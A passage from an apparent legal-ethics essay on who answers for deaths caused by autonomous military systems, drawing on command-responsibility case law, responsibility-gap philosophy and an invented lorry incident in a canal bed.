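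A weakness in Buchan and Tsagourias's proposal is that a commander who releases a weapon that nobody can reach may escape liability for lack of effective control, while one who installs a live feed and an abort command gains effective control and, with it, possible liability. They reply in part that the duty to control continues after launch, and that reasonable commanders don't deploy weapons they can't control. But effective control is a separate element of the offence, and it must be proved even if the deployment was unreasonable.

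Spadaro thinks the comparison with soldiers fails. Commanders direct, limit and withdraw every kind of weapon, and this doesn't make the weapons their subordinates. She goes through ten signs of effective control that ICC judges listed in the case of the Congolese politician Jean-Pierre Bemba. Most make sense only for people, such as the power to promote and discipline members of the force, or whether the superior represents the ideology of their movement. Military training also assumes common sense and a basic morality, which a drone lacks. Spadaro cites a study in which staff of the Dutch defence ministry attributed more agency to an autonomous weapon than to a drone with a human operator. This helps explain why the comparison appeals to people, but their impressions don't make a weapon a subordinate in law.

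Spadaro's best argument is that a superior must be able to punish crimes or refer them to the authorities, and can do neither with a machine. Buchan and Tsagourias answer that the ICC's trial judges defined "repress" broadly enough to include restraining or holding back, so a commander could repress a weapon's violations by repairing it or taking it out of service. Their reading is ingenious, but it turns a rule about disciplining people into one about maintaining equipment. Spadaro's account of the present law is more convincing, though states could change the law.

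Command responsibility can still apply to crimes committed by the people who work with the weapon. The operator in the valley and the officers who maintain the drone and load its target list are the commander's subordinates. If one of them uses the drone to commit a war crime, the commander may be liable for failing to prevent or punish that crime.

### Whether anyone has committed a crime

The operator obeyed an order to leave the screen off and didn't know about the families. Because he didn't intend to attack civilians, he probably committed no war crime. Spadaro concludes that the operator's superior can't be liable under this doctrine either, because it requires that a subordinate has committed, or is about to commit, a crime with all its elements, including the mental one. By keeping the operator ignorant, the order would therefore also protect the commander from liability under the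 doctrine.

Buchan and Tsagourias try to avoid this result. They first suggest that a machine could have the required knowledge, since it can detect a situation and predict the effects of its actions. They rely more on the argument that the harmful act is enough, even without a guilty mind. They point out that a commander must step in before a crime is complete and may be liable without knowing which subordinate is responsible. They also compare the machine to a soldier who kills civilians while mentally impaired. The soldier may have an excuse, but a superior who could have stopped him remains responsible.

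Spadaro replies that excuses of this kind are exceptional, whereas a machine never has a guilty mind. If the harmful act alone were enough to convict, a commander could be convicted of a war crime for an accident. That would greatly extend criminal liability, and states haven't clearly agreed to it.

The legal position changes when people learn about the first mistake. Suppose the family's relatives complain that afternoon, and the next day the operator sends the same drone, unrepaired, over the same road. Spadaro says that a first malfunction may involve no war crime but puts both operator and superior on notice. The superior may then even have to take the system out of service until it is reprogrammed. Even so, an ICC prosecutor would have to prove the operator's intent and knowledge, and one mistaken strike doesn't make the next one virtually certain.

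Unarmed systems fall outside the doctrine unless their use leads to a war crime. If planning software reroutes the trucks and leaves a unit without ammunition, its commander may lose her post, but she hasn't failed to prevent an international crime.

### What the commander knew or should have known

Now suppose the operator does commit a crime. He switches the screen on at ten, recognises the families and deliberately lets the drone attack them. The commander never asks what happened. Whether she is liable depends partly on which court tries her.

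The statute of the Yugoslavia tribunal covered superiors who knew of a crime or "had reason to know". In *Blaškić*, the trial judges read that phrase strictly. They quoted an authoritative commentary under which commanders must be "constantly informed" of how their subordinates carry out their tasks, and held that ignorance was no defence if it resulted from negligence. This reading came close to requiring commanders to monitor execution in order to avoid criminal liability.

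The appeal judges overturned that interpretation. They held that a superior is liable only if information was available that would have put him on notice of subordinates' offences, and that the statute did not make it an offence to neglect the duty to acquire information. They also endorsed an earlier Rwanda tribunal decision that rejected negligence as a basis for such liability. Even the prosecution had conceded that "had reason to know" doesn't mean "should have known".

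The mission log matters a great deal under this standard because the appeal judges in the *Čelebići* case, about a prison camp in Bosnia, said that information only has to be available to the superior, who need not have read it. A commander who receives a report headed "civilian vehicle hit" and leaves it unopened would probably be on notice. A log on a server that only an engineer can decode is a much weaker basis for finding notice. Buchan and Tsagourias similarly say that a court can't infer actual knowledge when a weapon's reports are incomplete, unintelligible or too large to manage. Under the tribunal standard, commanders who choose not to read their reports therefore have a poor defence, but they may have a good one if they arrange to receive no information at all.

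The *Blaškić* judgment covers ordering and command responsibility in neighbouring parts, which makes it easy to misread. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) correctly reports that the appeal judges rejected "should have known", but supports this with the judges' remark that knowing of "any kind of risk, however low" isn't enough. That remark comes from the part on ordering. It explains why a person who gives an order must be aware of a substantial likelihood of crime, and it doesn't set the test for a superior who failed to act.

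Information may put a superior on notice even if it doesn't show a substantial likelihood of a crime. The Case Matrix Network, which collects rulings on international crimes, quotes a later judgment of the Rwanda tribunal in the case of Augustin Bizimungu. The test there was whether the superior had information "sufficiently alarming" to put him on notice of a risk of similar crimes and justify further inquiry. One credible complaint that the operator had let the drone attack civilians might meet that test, even though it wouldn't show that his next mission was likely to end in a crime. Someone who applied the remark about low risks to superiors might wrongly conclude that the commander could ignore the complaint.

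Article 28 of the Rome Statute is stricter with military commanders than with civilian superiors. Commanders can be held responsible if they knew of their troops' crimes or, in the circumstances at the time, "should have known". Civilian superiors must have known or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated crimes. In the Bemba case in 2009, ICC pre-trial judges said the "should have known" test requires commanders to make a more active effort to find out what their troops are doing, even if no information about crimes is available. The trial judges later left the point undecided, so this reading isn't settled.

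According to Buchan and Tsagourias, Article 28 would require a commander to learn what her weapons can and can't do, question the information they give her, and follow reports of defects. If she fails to install a software update that would help a weapon distinguish civilian from military targets, a court might find that she should have known about the danger. She would not be liable for a reasonable assessment that turned out to be wrong, and she would not have to foresee every way an adaptive weapon might behave.

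Under this rule, choosing not to know isn't a defence if a reasonable commander would have looked. The commander in the valley had a working feed and a free operator, and asked no questions after the mission, so she would struggle to explain why she didn't know about his crime. If the enemy had jammed the link and she had read the log as soon as the drone returned, she would have a much better explanation. But Article 28 doesn't make failing to look a crime in itself. The prosecutor still has to prove the subordinate's crime and the other elements.

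### Failure to prevent or punish

A superior must take necessary and reasonable measures, meaning suitable steps within her actual power. ICC judges have mentioned training troops in the law of war, planning operations to reduce the risk of crimes, and securing reports that troops acted lawfully. The last comes closest to a duty to review missions. For autonomous weapons, Spadaro would have commanders train operators in the risks of malfunction, limit where and when a weapon operates, and obtain reports on its attacks. Buchan and Tsagourias would add thorough testing and real-time supervision. A court would ask whether each measure was reasonable in the circumstances, so the measures they list are not fixed obligations.

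The duty to punish is separate from the duty to prevent, so a superior who could have done nothing to stop a crime can still be guilty of ignoring it afterwards. The appeal judges in *Blaškić* cited two trials from the 1940s to support this distinction. A tribunal in Tokyo convicted Hideki Tojo, Japan's wartime prime minister, finding among other things that he had neither called for a report on the Bataan Death March nor punished anyone for it. An American military tribunal convicted the German field marshal Wilhelm List, who never called anyone to account after reports had put him on notice that thousands of people had been unlawfully killed in reprisals.

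This is a problem for a commander who accepts results without reviewing them. If information points to a crime by the operator, she must have someone investigate, even if the mission succeeded. She can sometimes meet her duty by reporting the matter to the competent authorities, as the appeal judges also accepted.

The tribunals and the ICC have generally required the superior to have had control when the subordinates committed the crime, so a change of command can leave a gap in liability. A new commander who opens an old log and finds evidence of an attack on civilians would not be liable under the doctrine for that attack. Buchan and Tsagourias think she should have a duty to act on the evidence. On either view, she now has information about the danger of using the same people and weapon again.

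### Bemba and commanders at a distance

The Bemba case is the ICC's main guidance on superiors who are far from their forces. Bemba led the Movement for the Liberation of Congo, whose troops fought in the neighbouring Central African Republic between October 2002 and March 2003. According to the ICC's *Non-authoritative summary of appeal judgment* (2018), the trial judges convicted him in 2016 for murder, rape and pillaging by his troops, and sentenced him to 18 years in prison.

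In June 2018, the appeal judges overturned the conviction by three votes to two. They found that some of the acts were outside the charges and that the trial judges had made serious errors about the measures Bemba took. One error was giving too little weight to how hard it is for a remote commander with troops in a foreign country to investigate and prosecute crimes. In a passage reproduced in *Commanders' duty and the administration of justice* (2018), the majority added that a court can't fault a commander's measures merely because of "shortfalls in their execution". If he sets up an independent inquiry, for example, he has to leave it free to do its work.

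The two dissenting judges would have upheld the conviction and disagreed with the majority about whether Bemba had done enough (ICC, 2018). Amnesty International's *Remoteness in itself cannot serve as a defence to command responsibility* warns that general distinctions based on location could help distant commanders avoid their duties. It also notes that the trial judges had considered how far Bemba was from his troops.

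The majority treated distance as relevant to what a commander could reasonably do, not as a defence in itself. That leaves open what he should have known. A commander whose drone is out of radio range could likewise argue that distance limited her ability to stop it. But a commander who switches off a working feed creates her own difficulties, whereas Bemba's came largely from operating in another country. She can also read the drone's log when it returns, however far away it was during the strike.

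Article 28 also requires that the subordinates committed their crimes "as a result of" the superior's failure to exercise proper control. The judges in *Blaškić* declined to require proof of this link in every case, and Buchan and Tsagourias show that ICC judges disagree about it. Some would ask whether it was highly probable that proper action would have prevented the crime, while two of the appeal judges in *Bemba* rejected the need for a causal link.

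If the court does require a link, it matters how much time the commander had to prevent the attack. Suppose the operator points the drone at the families and it fires four seconds later. A supervisor standing beside him might not have reacted in time, and the defence would argue that watching would have made no difference. That argument is much weaker if the operator had done the same thing the week before, because a commander who reviewed that mission could have taken him off the console.

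## Who is left to answer under each choice

Courts will rarely be able to convict a commander just for failing to monitor an autonomous system. But if the system kills a civilian, people will still want to know who was to blame, who can explain the death and who should compensate the family. The answers depend partly on whether anyone was monitoring the system.

### A delivery through a canal bed

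In an invented incident, a colonel orders an uncrewed lorry to take ammunition to an outpost by noon. Shelling has blocked the road, so the lorry's software reroutes it along a dry canal bed, where families fleeing the fighting have built shelters out of plastic sheeting. The software classifies the sheeting as loose rubbish, and the lorry drives over two shelters at 40 kilometres an hour, killing four people. It reaches the outpost at 11.40 and reports that it has met its objective.

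The manufacturer had found in tests that the software sometimes confused sheeting with rubbish, and had put a warning in the manual. The colonel had read the warning but didn't think of it, because she expected the lorry to stay on the road, though she hadn't ordered it to.

In the unwatched version, the colonel has switched off the radio link so that the enemy can't locate the lorry by its signals, and nobody sees the canal bed during the journey. In the watched version, the link is on and a corporal monitors six lorries on one screen. He gets a notice that this lorry has left the road for "passable ground". The shelters are visible on its video feed for nine seconds, but for the first five he is busy with another lorry stuck in a ford. When he looks back, he needs a moment to realise there may be people under the sheeting. He presses the stop button too late for a loaded lorry to brake.

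| | Nobody watching | Corporal watching |
|---|---|---|
| **Commander** | Knew of the warning but not of the shelters. Could have ordered the lorry to halt if the road was blocked. | Knew the same. Could also have given the corporal fewer lorries. |
| **Operator** | Nobody had this job. | Knew that the lorry had left the road. Had a stop button and nine seconds of video, but five other lorries to watch. |
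| **Developer** | Knew that the software confused sheeting with rubbish. Could have fixed it or made the lorry stop when unsure. | Knew the same. Could also have made the lorry wait for approval before leaving the road. |
| **State** | Knew of the warning when it approved the lorry. Could have demanded a fix or banned off-road use. | Knew the same. Could also have limited the number of lorries per operator. |

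The colonel, the developer and the state made much the same mistakes in both versions. The version with monitoring adds only the corporal, who had the least influence over the mission but was the final person able to stop it.

### Whether the unwatched lorry leaves nobody responsible

Some philosophers think that nobody can fairly be blamed for what a sufficiently independent machine does. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) makes this argument about machines that learn. We hold people responsible for what they control, and we normally use a machine's manual to determine who controls it. If a candle burns normally and sets fire to a house, the owner is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. This way of assigning responsibility fails when a machine changes its own rules during use.

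Matthias imagined a Mars vehicle that learns from video which ground is easy to cross, and then falls into a hole. The operator on Earth didn't steer it there, and the programmer wrote a reasonable algorithm. The vehicle relied on what it had learned on Mars, so nobody had enough control to be responsible for the loss. Matthias called this a responsibility gap, and he didn't think society could realistically avoid it by giving up such machines.

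Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies similar reasoning to war crimes. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People can fight a war justly only if someone can fairly answer for the deaths in it.
2. The weapon's designers can't fairly answer for a choice that they could neither predict nor control, especially if they had warned the buyer that it might attack the wrong targets.
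3. The commander can't fairly answer for it either, because the orders influenced the weapon's choice but didn't determine it.
4. The machine can't answer for it, because nobody can punish something that doesn't suffer.
5. Nobody else is left, so it is wrong to use such a weapon.

Sparrow defends the first premise by appealing to what we owe the people we kill. He argues that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why, and that an army that kills without anyone accepting responsibility treats its enemies like vermin. He accepts that some accidents are nobody's fault, but he objects to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible. He supports the second premise by comparing designers to parents, who don't answer for what their children do after leaving home.

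Critics mostly attack the third premise. Sparrow accepts that an officer who fires artillery is responsible if the shells land off target, because the officer took that risk. He thinks a more autonomous weapon is different because it really chooses its targets. He compares it to a child soldier, who is not fully under the commander's control but is too young to take the blame. However, he admits that the sense in which a machine "could" attack the wrong target remains somewhat mysterious. In the canal bed, the lorry mistook sheeting for rubbish, which is more like a shell landing off target than a decision to kill. So even on Sparrow's account, the colonel can probably answer for the deaths.

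Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, argues that responsibility lies with the people who delegate a task to a machine, because they ought to recognise what it can't do. He draws on the case of Steven Green, an American soldier who told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill. His unit kept him in the field in Iraq, where he and other soldiers raped and murdered a fourteen-year-old girl and killed her parents and sister. Schieman blames both Green and the leaders who had overwhelming evidence that Green was unfit to be a soldier. He treats these as largely separate judgments. If so, the leaders would still bear their share of the blame if Green had been a machine that nobody could blame. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, also thinks the military chain of command can settle who is responsible.

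Wood (2026) makes a similar case for systems that nobody can guide or override after launch. He thinks the limits a commander sets beforehand count as real control, as long as the system extends the commander's will and the commander hasn't offloaded the decision onto it. He assumes the people involved act in good faith. The colonel acted in good faith, but she set no limit on leaving the road, and that omission is a good reason to blame her.

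These replies show that someone is always responsible for the decision to deploy, but not that someone is always to blame. Suppose the manufacturer had tested the lorry thoroughly around tents and found no problem, and nobody had any reason to expect families in the canal bed. The colonel would still be responsible for sending the lorry, and four people would still have died, but she would have done nothing wrong.

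The philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller think we can accept some cases where no one is responsible for a harm. We still build bridges, even though they sometimes collapse when everyone has taken reasonable care. Simpson and Müller would also accept autonomous systems if the systems reduce both the overall risk and the risk to each person, and fail as rarely as the technology allows. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* also argues that a responsibility gap isn't necessarily a problem.

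Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021) agrees that some gaps are tolerable, but objects that nobody has yet established what reasonable care means for such machines. If engineers decide how safe is safe enough, they may honestly conclude that nobody was at fault when the public would disagree. Courts faced a similar problem with medical negligence, and have moved away from relying only on doctors' opinions of what a doctor should have done. In the canal case, the manufacturer might think a warning in the manual was enough, while the families might reasonably think the manufacturer should have fixed the software.

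### How blame falls on the person at the screen

Sparrow expects that putting a person in charge of the final decision will solve the problem only for a time, because faster combat and vulnerable radio links will push armies to remove that person. He also doubts that this arrangement always settles who is responsible. A pilot who attacks an aircraft because software has marked it as hostile relies on a judgement that the pilot didn't make.

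In the watched version of the canal incident, investigators would soon find the corporal. Their records would show that he received a notice, had nine seconds of video and pressed the stop button too late. He would be what Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, calls a moral crumple zone, a person who absorbs the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

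One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve had stuck open and cooling water was draining away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water, and the operators relied on another reading that misled them into shutting off the emergency pumps. This made the accident much worse, and newspapers at first blamed human error. They gave less attention to the managers, who had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe, and to the designers, who had built a control room that hid the information the operators needed.

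Elish finds something similar in aviation, where regulators treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a set amount of time to take over. If the handover then goes badly, the software has still met its standard, so only the pilot can have failed. An army could approve the lorry in the same way, on condition that it notifies an operator when it leaves the road. The lorry did notify an operator in the canal incident, so by that standard only the corporal failed.

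Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s a computerised radiation machine, the Therac-25, gave patients massive overdoses while its display showed that it had delivered none. Journalists and plaintiffs blamed the machine and its manufacturer. Elish points out that the technicians had no way of knowing about the fault, apart from patients' complaints of pain, and that the public heard of the accidents only after months of inquiries. This implies that a blank screen would have protected the corporal better than the nine seconds of video, which were too short to be much use to him but make him look guilty.

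Someone in a moral crumple zone may still have done something wrong. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The software had misclassified her, and the car's own emergency braking was off while Uber's system was driving. The safety driver, who had been looking down shortly before the crash, failed at her job, but other people had chosen to make her attention the last safeguard. Within days, the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and left open the possibility of charges against the driver. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge the company, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

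Elish writes mainly about how the American press and public assign blame, and she chose a few well-known accidents, so her work can't establish how often operators take more than their share of the blame. Human factors research supports part of her argument by showing that people monitor reliable automation poorly. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado had the authority to hold fire, but little information or training that would have led them to do so.

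### Different gaps in the two versions

Whether anyone is to blame is only part of the problem. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish four gaps:

- a *culpability gap*, where nobody is fairly to blame for a harm;
- a *moral accountability gap*, where people can't explain to one another what they did and why;
- a *public accountability gap*, where officials can't explain their actions to a body that can question and judge them;
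- an *active responsibility gap*, where people don't know of their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to carry it out.

If nobody watches the lorry, there is a moral accountability gap, because the colonel can't explain why it turned into the canal bed until an engineer reads the log. Even then, the engineer may know only that the software classified the sheeting as rubbish, not why. If nobody opens the log and no survivor reaches the authorities, there is also a public accountability gap, because the army reports a successful delivery and parliament has no reason to ask questions. The culpability gap is fairly small, since the colonel and the manufacturer both knew of the warning. It would be much larger if neither had reason to suspect a problem.

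In the watched version, the army learns of the deaths at once because the corporal saw them, and an inquiry can begin. But the army can blame the corporal and end the inquiry before anyone asks who gave him six lorries. Punishing him would seem to close the culpability gap, but if he couldn't have stopped the lorry in time, the people more to blame would have escaped punishment.

Monitoring also opens a gap in active responsibility. The corporal knows his duty but can't carry it out while watching six lorries on the screen. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give a similar example of soldiers who know they must use a new weapon lawfully but fail to because of poor training or pressure from superiors. The colonel may also set looser limits because someone is watching, and the manufacturer may leave the software unfixed because the manual tells operators to stay alert.

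The families are still better placed when someone monitors the system, because investigators then have a witness and a reason to begin. In a good inquiry, they can work back from the corporal to the people who set his task. If no one monitors the system, there may be no inquiry.

### Tracing responsibility to someone who never watched

A good inquiry needs a way to decide where to stop. Santoni de Sio and the philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven developed one in 2018 as part of their account of meaningful human control. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe two conditions for this control, which apply to the machine together with the people and organisation around it.

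The *tracking* condition requires the whole arrangement to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. The colonel had a strong reason to avoid shelters with people in them. Neither the lorry nor anyone supervising it responded to that reason, so the condition was not met.

The *tracing* condition requires at least one person involved in designing, developing or using the system to understand what it can and can't do. That person must also know that others may rightly hold them responsible for its behaviour, and be able to fulfil that role. They don't have to watch the mission. A machine may even operate without supervision if its surroundings are simple enough for it to interpret, as they are for a self-driving car in its own lane with readable signs. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think today's battlefields are usually too difficult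 for this.

In the watched version, responsibility does not trace to the corporal. He knew he had to prevent accidents, but he lacked the time to do so and, unless someone had shown him the manual, did not properly understand the software's weakness. The colonel had read the warning, understood her role and could have changed the order, so responsibility traces to her in both versions, with the radio link on or off.

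Tracing fails if the knowledge and the authority belong to different people. Suppose the warning had stayed in the manufacturer's test files. An engineer would have understood the weakness but had no say in the mission, and the colonel in charge wouldn't have known about it. Neither would meet the condition alone, and combining what the engineer knew with the colonel's authority wouldn't make either of them responsible. The account is therefore more useful before a mission than after it. If an army can't name someone who has both the knowledge and the authority, it should train someone or not send the lorry.

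Wood objects to the tracking condition. He imagines a smart thermostat that keeps his office at a temperature he finds comfortable. One day he wears a thick sweater, so the thermostat cools the room and puts a visiting colleague with a medical condition at risk. The thermostat hasn't responded to Wood's moral reason for keeping the room warm, but he thinks it is still under his control and that he has neglected his duty to the colleague.

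This describes the colonel well, since she also forgot something she had a duty to remember. If the failure of tracking meant that nobody had controlled the lorry, she could use that as an excuse. But Santoni de Sio and Mecacci say that a commander with enough knowledge and training can be culpable for knowingly deploying an unpredictable system that kills civilians. They and Wood would hold the colonel responsible, and they disagree mainly on whether to call the arrangement "controlled".

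### Making the state answer

Under the law of state responsibility, a state answers for its agents' breaches of the law of war. Families don't have to prove that a particular soldier intended harm, and the state can't avoid responsibility by blaming the soldier. Bo and colleagues describe this as collective responsibility that complements the prosecution of individuals.

But somebody still has to prove a breach. The colonel may have breached the duty of constant care by giving the order, since she had read the warning and set no limit. If everyone took reasonable care and the lorry failed anyway, there may be no breach and the state may owe nothing. Bo and colleagues say it can be hard to establish when an unintended incident counts as a violation. When many people each contributed a little, it may also be hard to find out who breached which duty and when. Digital logs could help investigators,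 though opaque software could make their work harder.

International law usually leaves it to the victims' state to bring such a claim, and state immunity often prevents the families from suing a foreign army in their own courts. State responsibility can therefore narrow the public accountability gap if another government is willing to press for an explanation. It can't close the culpability gap, because it doesn't identify a person who deserves blame. It also does little to give an officer the time or knowledge to prevent the next accident.

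The American law professor Rebecca Crootof has proposed a system of "war torts" for cases where no one is guilty of a crime. A tort is a wrong for which the person responsible owes compensation. In 2016 she argued that states should be liable for serious violations of the law of war by autonomous weapons even if nobody acted intentionally or recklessly. In 2022 she extended the idea to other harm that armed forces cause civilians, including harm from lawful acts. Under the 2022 proposal, the state would compensate the families in the canal bed in both versions of the incident, even if the colonel and the manufacturer had done nothing wrong. The ordinary law of state responsibility may give the families nothing in that case.

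War torts would therefore provide compensation without anyone having to settle the dispute between Sparrow and his critics. They would also reduce the pressure to find a guilty corporal, because the families' money wouldn't depend on it. Crootof expects the cost to encourage states to take more care. However, her system is only a proposal, and the families would still have to learn whose lorry it was and show that it caused the deaths. That could be difficult in the unwatched version if the army kept the log to itself.

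No-fault payments also have limits. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn, about AI in general, that organisations with enough money may pay and carry on, and that liability doesn't punish dangerous conduct that hurts nobody. If the lorry had driven through the same canal bed the day before the families arrived, the state would have owed nothing and might have learned nothing. Money also doesn't give relatives the explanation that Sparrow thinks we owe them. Basim Razzo, who lost four relatives in the coalition's 2015 air strike near Mosul, refused the $15,000 that the US military offered him. Requiring a state to publish the cause of each accident when it pays would also address the moral and public accountability gaps.

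### The captain who was asleep

Navies have long dealt with harm that a commander neither ordered nor saw. Early on 17 June 2017, the American destroyer USS Fitzgerald was crossing busy shipping lanes near Japan. The captain had gone to bed and left the officer of the deck in charge of navigation. The rules of the sea required the Fitzgerald to keep clear of three approaching ships. The officers on watch misidentified one of them, the ACX Crystal, and decided not to change course for it. They realised the danger about a minute before the collision, which killed seven sailors.

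Navy procedures had required the officer of the deck to call the captain, and the officer didn't. The requirement was in effect a reporting trigger, and it failed because it depended on the person who had misjudged the situation. The Navy still removed the captain from command and brought charges against him. According to Pyle (2019), in *The Culture of Command*, it later dismissed all the charges for reasons unrelated to their substance. Pyle, a US Navy lawyer, distinguishes the criminal doctrine of command responsibility from this naval tradition, under which a captain can lose command without being convicted of anything.

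Pyle imagines the same night with an automated system steering the ship. The captain has switched it on, as regulations allow, and gone to bed. The system misidentifies the Crystal and stays on course. Pyle would still hold the captain responsible. She argues that if captains answer for officers who may be tired, careless or disobedient, they should also answer for a machine that follows its programming more predictably.

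This comparison is less convincing for machines that learn, which Matthias thought neither makers nor operators could predict. Pyle replies that designers can set bounds that even a learning machine may not cross. Such bounds help, but the lorry's bounds included the canal bed. A captain can also train an officer, question their judgement and take them off the watch, but may be unable to correct a fault in the software. Pyle acknowledges that critics could object to this lack of influence, but answers that holding commanders responsible will discourage them from using machines whose behaviour is uncertain.

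Under the naval practice, the colonel would lose her command in both versions of the canal bed case. The army would find it hard to hold only the corporal responsible, and everyone would know before the mission who had to explain a disaster. The practice would also narrow the gap in active responsibility, because the colonel would have a strong personal reason to set limits, reduce the corporal's workload and keep the lorry out of places she hadn't checked.

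Dismissing the commander would not close the culpability gap if she had done nothing wrong. Sparrow's worry about punishing officers for events they couldn't control applies here, though less strongly than to a prison sentence, because command is a position of trust that an officer accepts on known terms. Her removal could still make her a more senior crumple zone. The manufacturer might go on selling the same software, the officials who approved it might keep their jobs, and the families would receive nothing from her dismissal.

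The naval practice has a further weakness when nobody is watching. A captain can't hide a collision between two ships, but the deaths could stay hidden because the lorry reported a successful delivery. If the colonel will lose her command when they come to light, she has a reason not to open the log. Someone outside her command would have to read it, even when the mission appears to have gone well.
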